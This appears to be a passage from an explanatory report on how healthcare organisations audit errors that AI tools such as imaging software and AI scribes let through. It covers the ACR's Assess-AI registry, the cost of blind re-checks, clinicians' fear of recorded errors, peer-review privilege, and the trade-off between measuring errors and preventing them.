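In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked when CMS would release the first audit and which accuracy measures it would use (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). Healthcare Dive reported that a House committee had voted unanimously that month to block funding for the programme.

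Radiology has guidance instead of a rule. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) announced that the college had approved standards for using AI in imaging. The text put to its council recommends that practices monitor accuracy, log when radiologists accept or override the AI, and compare their results with a national registry. It does not recommend blind re-reading of a random sample.

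ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that its registry, Assess-AI, compares the AI's result with findings that a language model extracts from each radiologist's report. If the AI misses a brain bleed and the radiologist signs a report that also misses it, the registry records agreement. If a department's radiologists stopped checking the AI, its agreement rate would rise. The registry is still useful for detecting changes such as a sudden increase in disagreements after a software update. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled by mid-2026.

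When organisations use AI scribes, NHS England tells them to audit clinical documentation continuously and to compare reported performance with what they observe. It lets them choose the sampling method and does not require them to calculate an error rate for signed notes.

### Why organisations rarely measure escaped errors

One reason is the time and money that checking takes. If a blind check takes 15 minutes, the 700 checks of undisputed replies in the clinics' larger audit would take 175 hours, or about a month of one clinician's time. A small practice needs nearly as many checks as a large hospital for the same precision, though several practices could pool their samples. Joining Assess-AI costs between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on size, plus a one-time $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries. Assess-AI is cheap partly because it uses reports that radiologists have already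 signed, but this also means it can't count escaped errors.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an error, so managers may doubt that the result means anything. One answer is to publish two figures, one for errors that any auditor identified and another for those that two auditors independently confirmed. If both fall over time, the disagreement matters less.

Professionals have reason to fear the consequences of a recorded error. PSQH's *Peer Review* (2012) describes a radiologist, under the invented name Dr. Jones, whose group re-read randomly selected scans without showing reviewers who had signed them. Within 48 hours, reviewers found that he had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Doctors immediately stopped the patient's blood thinner and the patient came to no harm, but the hospital then asked that Dr. Jones no longer read its scans.

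His record was good. Reviewers had found clinically significant errors in 0.9% of more than 1,400 randomly chosen cases, near the bottom of the 0.8% to 9.2% range in published studies. At his workload of 19,000 scans a year, that still implies about 171 errors. A group that never audited its work would have found far fewer and might never have faced such a request. A hospital that punishes the errors an audit finds therefore gives its contractors a reason not to audit. Teri Yates, who wrote the article, was an executive at a radiology company that sold this kind of quality programme, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

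Hospitals also fear lawsuits, because a patient's lawyer could use an audit to argue that the hospital knew its AI made mistakes. In the United States, most states keep the records of hospital peer review committees out of malpractice cases, and the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects safety information that providers assemble for specialised patient safety organisations. The protection varies between states and generally doesn't cover the patient's medical record. An audit by an insurer or a law firm would usually have to rely on other rules for protection.

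This privilege helps doctors discuss mistakes honestly, but it also discourages publication, because a hospital may worry that releasing part of a review will weaken its claim to keep the rest private. Some hospitals may therefore know more about their error rates than they publish. The 2005 act permits the release of information that doesn't identify any patient or provider, so a pooled rate from many hospitals would be easier to publish than one hospital's results.

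Outside pressure is also weak. HHS OIG recommended that CMS have hospital inspectors prioritize the requirement that hospitals track and reduce patient harm. OIG closed the recommendation in November 2025, although CMS had not carried it out.

### Measuring errors or preventing them

Organisations might do more good by spending some of their audit money on preventing errors. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer, so recording more errors would not by itself have made patients safer. Where a fix is cheap and obvious, organisations have little reason to measure the error rate first. For example, a law firm can start looking up every citation without knowing how many invented cases reach its briefs.

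The argument is weaker when an organisation has to choose between fixes. Patients notice a wrong appointment time or a rude sentence, but they seldom notice that a reply left out a warning. If the clinics rely on complaints, they will spend their money for preventing errors on the ones patients notice. A random sample might show that missing warnings are more common and more dangerous.

Finding out whether a fix worked takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the residual error rate from 3% to 1.5%, the clinics would need to check about 1,500 random replies before the change and 1,500 after it. At 15 minutes each, that would take 750 hours. A small clinic would do better to adopt a fix that a large health system or the software's supplier has already tested this way, and to use its own smaller sample to look for serious problems.
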